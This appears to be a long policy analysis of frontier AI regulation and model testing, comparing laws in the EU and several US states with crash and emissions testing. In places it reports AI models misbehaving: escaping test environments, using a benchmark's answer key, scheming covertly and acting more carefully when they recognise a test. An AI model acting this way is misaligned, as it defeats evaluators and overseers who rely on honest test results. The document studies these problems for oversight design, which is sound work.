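Signatories must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they list possible risks, write scenarios for the ones they identify, and run open-ended tests for unexpected abilities. They examine propensities as well as capabilities. As written, these requirements address blind spots more directly than a crash test or an impact ratio does, but the four named risks will probably still get most of the attention. A regulator can easily check whether a company has assessed those four, but when a company finds no other risks, the regulator may not be able to tell whether it searched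 carefully.

The company compares each risk with tiers it has defined in advance, and should release the model only if all the risks are acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and the company must leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do. But the company itself decides how much risk is acceptable. Setting this limit beforehand makes it harder to loosen when a profitable model exceeds it, though a company can still choose a lenient limit at the start.

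Before release, the company must also complete a model report explaining why it judged the remaining risks acceptable and documenting its analysis. The public may see little of this, because companies have to publish a summary only if the model could pose more risk than models already on the EU market, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce the risk.

The Commission could not enforce these rules for the first year. According to the timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu, its powers to request information, gain access to models and recall them began on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Access to models could matter most, because it would let the Commission's AI Office repeat a company's tests, as the technicians in Gujarat repeated the auditors' readings, instead of only reading about them.

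### Three American states

California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025. New York and Illinois have since adopted laws built on the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). How California carries out its law therefore matters elsewhere, as Ziosi points out in *Trust but Verify* (2026).

California's main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) explains that each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including how it uses outside assessors. According to the National Law Review, this duty is already in force.

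A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, reproduced on Public.Law, requires the developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how involved outside evaluators were. A company that used no outside evaluators could apparently say so and still comply.

Illinois went further in July 2026. It became the first state to require a yearly audit by an independent third party, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one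 of these things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts as such an incident if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This is one of the few places where the law covers what a model tends to do in ordinary use. But a company can only report deception it notices, so one that monitors its models closely may look worse than one that doesn't.

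The Act takes effect in January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company with revenue above $500 million, reputational damage from a bad audit may matter more than the fines.

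### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord on what Trump calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether the models behave as intended, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess those controls, and an independent committee of the board should oversee the process and make sure the company fixes any problems.

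The accord mentions cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also says companies should ensure that their models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), companies were already doing some of what it calls for, or had promised to. The accord leaves open the possibility of making the measures law later.

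The accord also leaves open who may act as an outside assessor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it sets no qualifications, does not define independence and has no rules on conflicts of interest. One company could hire demanding specialists and another a firm that helped design the controls under review, and both would have met their commitments. The objection is sound, although Desai's company sells AI assurance and would gain from stricter requirements.

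More than 100 researchers and others had proposed a stricter standard eleven days earlier. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar an evaluator from being owned or governed by a frontier AI company, doing other significant business with one, or accepting payment that depends on its findings. Illinois also forbids payment that depends on the result, and it bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other. But the developer still chooses and pays its auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did, so an auditor could be lenient in the hope of being hired again the next year.

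### Auditing a promise and testing a model

Under the Illinois law, a company must publish a framework and follow it. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The law does not require the auditor to test the model or to decide whether the framework is strict enough.

Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 60 of 100 problems about growing dangerous viruses. A company's testers give its new model one attempt at each problem and no internet access, and the model solves 45. The company records the result, a senior manager reviews it, and the company sells the model without the safeguards. The auditor checks every step and finds full compliance. An outside laboratory then gives the model a search tool and ten attempts at each problem, and the model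 solves 80.

The company has passed its audit with a model that is dangerous by the company's own standard. The framework never specified the number of attempts, just as the American seat-belt standard never specified the position of the test block. The company would also pass with a model that was very good at manipulating people if the framework did not cover manipulation, but a company with a harmless model could fail for publishing a change to its framework a month late.

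In engineers' terms, the audit is verification against requirements that the company wrote for itself. It is still useful because an auditor can catch a company that promised a test and skipped it under deadline pressure, which outsiders would struggle to discover. But holding companies to their promises also gives them a reason to promise less. The Illinois law lists ten topics that a framework must cover and sets no minimum standard for most of them, so a modest framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

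The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, would separate checking compliance from judging adequacy. Large developers would hire an auditor to check compliance with their own frameworks, much as in Illinois, although the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for those frameworks. The very largest developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the department, to judge whether their framework and safeguards are adequate. This organization would report at least every six months.

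The bill counts safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This makes the assessment a validation problem, and a very difficult one, because the assessor has to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. To get a licence, an assessor would have to submit its tests and methods for approval. It could lose the licence if the methods became obsolete or if it approved safeguards that turned out to be inadequate.

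Losing the licence would make the assessor bear some of the consequences of missing a risk, which is one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies for work that is hard to measure. The bill weakens this incentive by protecting licensed assessors from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

Testing a model's safety directly is also much harder than auditing compliance. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026*, by the digital-rights organisation CDT (2026), calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor intends. A model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be testing it. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes an experiment in which the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave frontier models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average,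 but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. A developer's own staff may therefore see slightly more careful behaviour than the public does.

Auditors' access also matters. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. The Illinois law gives auditors a right to the materials they reasonably need. The federal bill would add access to staff and computer systems, which would make it easier to find out why a company ran a test the way it did.

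### What a short list includes and leaves out

The lists overlap heavily, but the differences are important.

| Risk | EU Code | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act (a bill) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Named | Expert-level help | Help that is not publicly available | Biosecurity and chemical threats |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight | As in Illinois, plus help with cyber weapons | Named, including unintended hacking by the model |
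| Loss of control | Named | Model evades its developer or user | As in Illinois | Covered partly, through monitoring of alignment |
| Harmful manipulation | Named | Only as a crime such as extortion or fraud by an unsupervised model | As in Illinois | Not named |
| Duty to look for other risks | Yes | No | No | No explicit duty |

A short list of risks can be sensible because qualified testers are scarce, and a pandemic or an attack on a power grid could do more damage than thousands of ordinary software failures. Regulators also cannot wait for such a disaster to happen and then learn from it, as they can with a car crash. Burnat and Davidson's auditing model supports concentrating effort, provided that it goes to the most important harm.

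The list may not be drawing much effort away from other testing either. CSET cites a review from before the Code in which fewer than half of the companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. If companies were neglecting these risks, a requirement to test for them could add to the total amount of testing without reducing other tests.

An official list can instead be read as permission for companies to neglect the risks it omits. A manager who has to cut the testing budget will find it easier to cut work that no regulator will ask about. The case for a short list also depends on choosing the right risks, and CDT notes that there is little agreement on what the key risks are or how they might arise.

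The American definitions exclude several kinds of harm. If a chatbot gives 10,000 people harmful medical advice in separate conversations, it may injure far more than 50 people, but not in a single incident and not in any of the listed ways. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs each of the model's steps also seems to fall outside the Illinois definition, because a human is overseeing the model. The federal bill's clause on cyber weapons would probably cover some of these cases. Both definitions also exclude, by design, risks that nobody could foresee. A company's frontier AI framework need not address these harms, though other laws may cover some of them.

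Crowding out also depends on how much the tests have in common. Engineers can use the same secure test network to study cyberattacks and to see whether a model tries to escape its controls, so work on one risk should make work on the other easier. Studying manipulation may require human volunteers and months of observation, which would be of little use in testing biological knowledge. A list that omits manipulation is therefore more likely to draw effort away from manipulation than from an unlisted risk that shares equipment with the listed ones.

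The EU's rules look safer on this point because they name manipulation and require a search for other risks, but nobody has settled how much searching is enough. The size threshold in the American laws is probably a bigger problem than the number of risks they list, because adding a fifth or sixth kind of catastrophe would still leave out harms that build up one person at a time.

### Why this is not yet certification

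An airliner cannot carry passengers until the FAA has certified that its design meets the government's requirements. No rule in force for frontier AI requires this kind of certification before a model is released. An EU signatory reports to the AI Office but decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The Illinois auditor will examine the company once a year, and a bad report will not automatically take a model off the market.

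American car makers certify their own products, but against standards that NHTSA wrote. An AI developer in California or Illinois also writes the standard it certifies against. AI developers face no equivalent of the FAA's limits on failure rates, and Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit.

The federal bill would come closer. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development or use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, much as a regulator can ground an aircraft. But the bill's assessment rules mainly punish companies that avoid one, withhold information or misreport what they have done. A critical report would not by itself block a release.

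In June 2026, Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) criticises the framework as secretive. Early access lets officials look for dangers, but it amounts to certification only if they can also refuse to allow a release based on stated requirements.

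Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are also discussing an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He proposed a body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which regulates American stockbrokers and is funded by them. If a model had to pass that body's tests before release, frontier AI would have its first real certified metric. Developers' incentive to concentrate on the tested risks would then be as strong as carmakers' incentive was to reinforce the driver's side.

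## What frontier developers test, what they leave out, and why

No developer has yet needed a certificate to release a frontier model, so studies of what developers test mostly show how they behave without a certification requirement. The studies are a useful baseline because certification rules cannot have caused gaps in testing that existed before the rules.

Most of the evidence comes from published documents. A company may run a test without publishing the result, so a test missing from the documents may still have been run.

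### Social impacts in release reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines 186 reports that developers published alongside new models, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts. It scores each report from 0 to 3 on seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial cost, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic if it gave no evaluation, 1 if it only mentioned the topic vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result but explained little of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail to make sense of the result.

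Most scores were low. Only 15 of the 186 reports (8 percent) covered moderation labour at all. The table combines Reuel and colleagues' quarterly averages for four of the topics into yearly averages, giving each model equal weight.

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental cost | Moderation labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
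| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

Some of the decline may come from a change in who was releasing models. Academic and non-profit developers reported environmental costs more fully than companies did, and a few such reports can raise the average for a year with only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines between successive models from the same developer. Meta, for example, reported its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely in its most recent release. The average for bias then rose from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, but the third quarter had only 11 models, too few to show that the decline had ended.

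Outside researchers' evaluations were much more detailed than developers' own, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 respectively. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because Reuel and colleagues found the outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic. A study that ignored bias would not have turned up in the search for bias, whereas a release report that ignored bias scored 0. Outside researchers can test a model for bias themselves, but they need the developer's help to learn how much energy its training used or what its moderators earned.

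To find out why developers report so little, Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that build models. One at a for-profit developer said evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said companies avoid reporting their environmental impact to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention, partly because business customers fear embarrassment and partly because it is easier to define and measure.

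Ten interviews are too few to show how common these motives are, but the environmental scores are consistent with them. Developers reported energy use in 2022, so difficulty doesn't explain why they later stopped. Reuel and colleagues blame the gaps in privacy and moderation labour on a lack of reliable methods, but this is only partly convincing for labour, because a company needs no new method to publish what it pays its moderators.

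### Public benchmarks and the EU's categories

Developers also report scores on public benchmarks. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) checked how well six of these benchmarks cover the capabilities and propensities listed in the EU's Code of Practice. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to sort 194,955 questions into the Code's 22 categories, with some questions counting towards more than one. On a sample of 597 questions, its labels agreed well with those of human experts.

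| Category | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to present false information as fact | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Cyberattacks | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

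Even the large totals overstate the coverage. More than 88,000 of the questions about false information come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and they count only because a wrong answer is a false statement. One benchmark, BBQ, supplies about 96 percent of the questions on bias. Prandi and colleagues calculate that 88 percent of all the questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks, but that figure includes the questions on bias and false information. Only about one question in 300 tests manipulation, persuasion or deception directly.

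The zeros are less alarming than they look, because most of these benchmarks are collections of short questions. To test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, a tester has to build a simulated network and let the model work in it, perhaps for hours. One such test could take more effort than thousands of exam questions, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how testers divide their effort.

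The sample also left out developers' own tests for dangerous capabilities. Prandi and colleagues list a biosecurity test that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, but did not include it among the six benchmarks they analysed. Their study is good evidence that a company could not show compliance with the Code by running popular public benchmarks alone, but it does not show that developers leave oversight, self-replication or automated research untested.

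### What the system cards add

Recent system cards report tests in several of the areas where the six benchmarks had few or no questions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 covers automated AI research and alignment risk. Anthropic judged the alignment risk very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 assessed the model's covert capabilities. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported a suite of cyber tests and acknowledged greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

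OpenAI (2026) reported in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach "Critical" cyber capability under the company's own framework. The card also includes a suite of alignment tests. After the release, OpenAI updated some of them and published the model's results on the new versions. The company also tests for more ordinary harms. Its *Safety overview* covers how the model handles requests for help with fraud and how it treats users under 18.

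Outside testers have worked on the same neglected areas. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists some of their work in *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). METR, a non-profit evaluator, tested for replication, sabotage and the automation of AI research. Another evaluator, Apollo Research, tested for covert and deceptive behaviour. Some of this work predates the Code. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* records an evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, three months earlier.

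Developers still choose most of the tests. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 frontier system cards and found that 68 percent were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers paid for some of their work. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their use of outside evaluators, though doubts remain about the science and the evaluators' independence.

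The listed dangers also don't all get equal attention. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), OpenAI prioritized biology in its dangerous-capability tests for GPT-5. The tests included questions on five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release, and troubleshooting problems in virology and laboratory work.

Biology may get more attention partly because testers know how to measure it. They can compare a model's answers with an expert's, but no expert knows whether a model would escape its developer's control. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that tests can establish a model's minimum level of ability but not its maximum, and cannot robustly assess the risks of autonomous systems. Testing has advanced since then, but when testers fail to elicit an ability,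 a better attempt might still succeed. A developer's finding of "very low" alignment risk therefore rests on judgement as well as test scores.

### What the safety frameworks promise

Many of these tests follow from companies' own safety frameworks. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent.

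The scale is demanding, and it comes largely from a proposal led by one of the scorers. But a framework that combined the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could do much better by copying each other. This combined framework would score highest on governance, at 75 percent, and lowest on risk analysis, at 39 percent. Companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, but analysing AI risk may require methods that nobody has developed yet.

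Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on risks chosen in advance, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. All twelve scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk they would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. For loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Some weakened their commitments in later versions of their frameworks without clearly explaining why.

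Stelling and colleagues scored whether companies' documents contained commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises, so a low score does not prove that a company tests badly. Companies wrote most of these frameworks before any law punished them for breaking one, so fear of punishment explains little of the vagueness.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A test does little for safety if nobody acts on the result. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and colleagues reviewed 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models, 179 of which Casper and colleagues judged to be significant risks. They found no specific and proportionate public response to 154 of those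 179, or 86 percent.

A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. That is a sensible standard for accountability but a poor measure of what companies fixed. Suppose an outside team finds that a certain phrasing gets a model to help with a weapon. The company might retrain the model and say nothing, because an announcement would reveal the weakness to anyone still using the old version. It might already have found the problem itself, or it might have done nothing. A researcher reading public documents could not tell these three cases apart.

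The study may also miss some of the worst findings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes "exit clauses", which encourage developers to give evaluators access but let the developers block publication of the findings. The public may then learn only that a review took place. Under a more open arrangement, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and let it publish without their approval, although the final report did not mark every removal of supporting context.

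The 86 percent figure supports the claim that outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company fixed a problem, but it is weaker evidence that companies ignored the problems. An evaluator could learn more by repeating the original test on the company's current model, since a fix should show up in the results even if the company didn't announce it.

Public authorities did little more. Casper and colleagues traced 211 adverse findings and found that policymakers had taken up 40 of them. Only one of those 40 cases led to binding action.

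### Bonuses for certificates and budgets for safety

For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose employers used AI in their main business. Participants said bonuses often depended on company objectives such as obtaining a compliance certificate. This gave staff a financial reason to do the minimum, or even lie, and the process relied so heavily on good faith that they could get away with it.

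Some outside auditors, such as those for the information security standard ISO 27001, also discussed problems with a company before writing their official report, which gave the company a chance to settle them off the record. Two of the 15 participants, both in IT or cyber security, mentioned the financial pressure on auditors to sign off. The old audit system in Gujarat created the same pressure.

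The bonuses are direct evidence that individual employees can benefit from a certificate. But the researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and the sample included no machine-learning engineers. No participant described anyone dropping a particular safety test to get a certificate. The neglect they did describe had other causes. Testing for bias was usually informal and depended on one person's interest, and a senior data analyst said that leaders chose between models with their profit targets in mind.

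Regulation can also increase the resources for this work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who build or manage AI systems in companies. More than 120 of the studies reported that companies gave responsible-AI work, such as testing for bias or explaining a model's decisions, lower priority than other AI development. Several found that staff could overcome this by pointing to existing or expected laws. This worked especially well in companies that already had a strong legal or compliance department.

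As in the worked example with test budgets, a company can do more testing overall while doing less on a hazard that certification doesn't cover. If managers respond to a new law by hiring a responsible-AI team, total testing may rise enough that such hazards get more testing too. That increase will be smaller if the team spends all its time on the paperwork the law requires.

Deng and colleagues found that some companies had made good documentation part of an employee's performance targets, which kept people at a laborious task they might otherwise have dropped. Practitioners at other companies feared that documentation was becoming a box-ticking exercise. In regulated fields such as finance and healthcare, companies often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned anyone trained to do it.

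Privacy is the best case for comparing a regulated concern with others. It came first in all four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns, which the reviewers attribute to the influence of privacy laws. Fairness ranked low in two of those surveys, as expected if privacy laws had crowded out work on it, but fairly high in the other two. The surveys recorded opinions rather than hours worked, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments, so the evidence can suggest how regulation affects effort but not measure it.

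### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently when it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) gathers several published examples. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found and used the answer key to BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research. The model had first noticed that a question was oddly specific and guessed which benchmark it came from.

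A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. When Anthropic examined the internal activity of its models, it found signs that they recognised they were being tested in about 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark and 16 percent of a test involving destructive actions. In real conversations that users had agreed to share, the figure was below 1 percent.

Experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research suggest that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed a model's reasoning about whether it was being tested, and decreased when they added such reasoning. Training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims, reduced the misbehaviour the researchers observed but also made the models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models getting better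 at recognising tests.

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in ordinary use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 percent of test cases, so it appears to comply with a rule that allows up to 10 percent in ordinary use. But if the differential is −20 percentage points, because the model behaves better when it recognises a test, it schemes in 5 + 20 = 25 percent of ordinary cases.

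Running the same test more often would only measure the 5 percent more precisely, without revealing the problem. Mixing realistic cases with obvious tests would also hide the problem if the evaluator reported only the average. A model that misbehaves in all the realistic cases and none of the obvious tests scores 50 percent on an even mixture, the same as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The evaluator has to compare results from the two settings, which requires test cases that the model cannot easily distinguish from ordinary use.

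A model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence from propensity tests much more than the evidence from demonstrations of capability. A model that breaks into a network during a test has shown that it can do so under those conditions, whether or not it recognised the test. A low score for deception is much weaker evidence, because a model that recognised the test might have held back.

A model can learn the regular features of any test that is repeated. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised emissions tests, but an AI model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it. If it then behaves differently when tested, a developer could run the required test honestly and report the score accurately, and the public would still get a false picture. A certificate based on one published test could make this worse if developers trained their models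 on similar cases. Regulators might respond by relying mostly on capability tests, where a success is harder to dispute, and paying less attention to how models ordinarily behave.

### How much of the pattern predates the rules

Most of the gaps in reporting are older than the EU's and California's rules, which date from 2025. Environmental reporting fell most sharply between 2022 and 2023. Nothing in the interviews suggests that developers stopped reporting energy use because they expected the rules, though they could have been preparing for them by then.

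The neglected social impacts were known at the time, and companies had measured some of them before. Loss of control was also known, but it was much harder to measure. There may also be an unknown number of risks that developers have not recognized, since most frameworks contain almost no commitment to search for unfamiliar risks.

It is harder to tell whether effort followed a certified metric, though companies' own frameworks may have worked somewhat like one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes early company policies that set out when to test a model and when to halt its development or release. A team that must run those tests before a launch has a reason to prioritize them, even if no regulator requires them. Stelling and colleagues note that legislation now uses the frameworks as a source. This may partly explain the overlap between the risks companies test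 and the risks the laws list.

No developer has published the budgets or staff hours that would show whether tests for biological or cyber risks took resources from work on bias or labour conditions. The interviews offer simpler explanations for the neglect of bias and labour conditions, including weak customer demand, fear of bad publicity, politics and a shortage of good methods. This neglect arose without a certificate, as it did with Epic's sepsis model. The developer who mentioned regulation described it as a reason to run evaluations, not to drop them.

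So far, the rules seem more likely to have added tests than displaced them. That could change as the incentives grow stronger. EU enforcement is only just beginning, and the Illinois audits are still to come. If AI companies start paying bonuses for clean audits, their staff will have the same reason to focus on the certificate as the people McCormack and colleagues interviewed.

Researchers could look for evidence that the laws crowd out work on other risks by repeating Reuel and colleagues' scoring in a few years and adding the risks that the laws name. If the laws have this effect, reports from developers above the legal size thresholds should become more detailed on the named risks and less detailed on others, while reports from smaller developers should change much less. This would still show only what companies chose to publish, not what their engineers worked on.

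## Design features that kept measurement tied to real risk

Regulators and ratings bodies in older industries have dealt for decades with companies that learn to pass a test. Assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common pool made auditors in Gujarat report more truthfully, but they still measured only the nine pollutants on their list. Other reforms are meant to catch problems that a list omits, and some of these are beginning to appear in frontier AI oversight.

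### Tests that change

Euro NCAP, a European consumer ratings body, has awarded stars to new cars since 1997 and makes them harder to earn every few years. The Fiat Punto got five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, mostly because Fiat had not updated the car to meet the stricter requirements. The Renault Zoe also fell from five stars to none, between 2013 and 2021, but in that case Renault had made the car worse by replacing a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. Few buyers would have heard about the change if Euro NCAP had not tested the car again.

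Euro NCAP also varies the conditions within a test. To rate how well a car protects a pedestrian's head, it divides the bonnet and windscreen into a grid and lets the manufacturer predict the result at each point. The laboratory picks some points at random and fires a dummy head at them. If the manufacturer predicted a score of 10 for that sample and the car earns 8, Euro NCAP multiplies the predicted score for the whole grid by 0.8. The manufacturer can't prepare only the sampled points, because it doesn't know which they will be, and on average it gains nothing by exaggerating its predictions.

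Euro NCAP's star ratings track real injuries. Using Swedish crash records, Kullgren, Lie and Tingvall (2010) estimated in *Comparison Between Euro NCAP Test Results and Real-World Crash Data* that the risk of death was 68 percent lower in five-star cars than in two-star cars, with a wide margin of error of 32 points either way. The study can't separate the benefit of revising the tests from the benefit of having them.

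A programme can revise its tests regularly and still leave a flaw in one of them for years. Euro NCAP's main frontal test kept the same basic set-up from 1997 until 2020. The car hit a stationary barrier, and the score covered only the people inside. A heavy car with a stiff front could therefore score well and still be dangerous to whoever it hit. The replacement test uses a moving barrier and deducts points from cars that would do too much damage to another vehicle.

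AI developers replace their tests often, usually because the tests have become too easy or the models have already been trained on the questions. OpenAI disclosed, for example, that material from several benchmarks had leaked into GPT-4's training data. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026, *Issues in Science and Technology*) argues that a better benchmark is only a temporary fix. It recommends that oversight bodies regularly check whether each metric still tracks the risk it stands for. Warning signs would include scores that suddenly reach the ceiling, leading models that become hard to tell apart, and benchmark gains that do not show up in real use. Every major evaluation framework would also have a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless someone revalidates it.

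They favour several metrics over a single score. For hiring software, this would mean separately measuring accuracy, differences in selection rates between groups, and stability when the applicant pool changes. New York's impact ratio covers only selection rates.

The case for sunset clauses is good, but Gasser and colleagues overstate how quickly and surely metrics decay. They write as if a model adapts to a test while taking it, but a model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. Most adaptation of this kind happens in later training, and developers can try to keep the test out of the training data. Gasser and colleagues also treat decay as inevitable under enough pressure. Carmakers worked hard to score well on the small overlap test, and the result was stronger cars and fewer driver deaths. A metric can remain reliable when the easiest way to raise the score is to reduce the risk.

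Euro NCAP's random testing of grid points may be easier to copy than a general duty to reconsider everything. An AI developer could predict its model's score with different tools and numbers of attempts, and an outsider could test a few of those combinations at random. The Illinois law does not require auditors to test the model at all.

### Measurement on the road and in patients

Europe's limits on nitrogen oxides from diesel cars became much stricter between the Euro 4 standard in 2005 and Euro 6 in 2014. For years, the cars were tested only in a laboratory. The table compares the limits with the German environment agency's estimates of what the cars emitted on the road, in milligrams per kilometre.

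| Standard | Laboratory limit | Estimated average on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Euro 4 | 250 | 674 |
| Euro 5 | 180 | 906 |
| Euro 6, before on-road tests | 80 | 507 |
| Euro 6, with the first on-road tests | 80 | about 50 |

Nitrogen oxide emissions from diesel cars on the road rose under Euro 5, even though the legal limit fell. From September 2017, new types of car also had to pass the Real Driving Emissions test, in which a technician attaches portable instruments to the exhaust and drives for at least 90 minutes through town, country and motorway traffic. The law at first let diesel cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and later cut the allowance to 1.43 times.

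The new test explains only part of the fall from 507 to about 50. The Volkswagen scandal had also brought prosecutions and frightened buyers away from diesel, and the pollution controls on the newest cars had had the least time to wear. Still, the size and timing of the fall are some of the best evidence that moving a measurement closer to real use can change what engineers build.

The on-road test excludes extreme temperatures, high altitudes and very aggressive driving, so software could still behave differently in those conditions. It also sets no limit on carbon dioxide, so a plug-in hybrid can pass even if its fuel consumption is several times the official figure.

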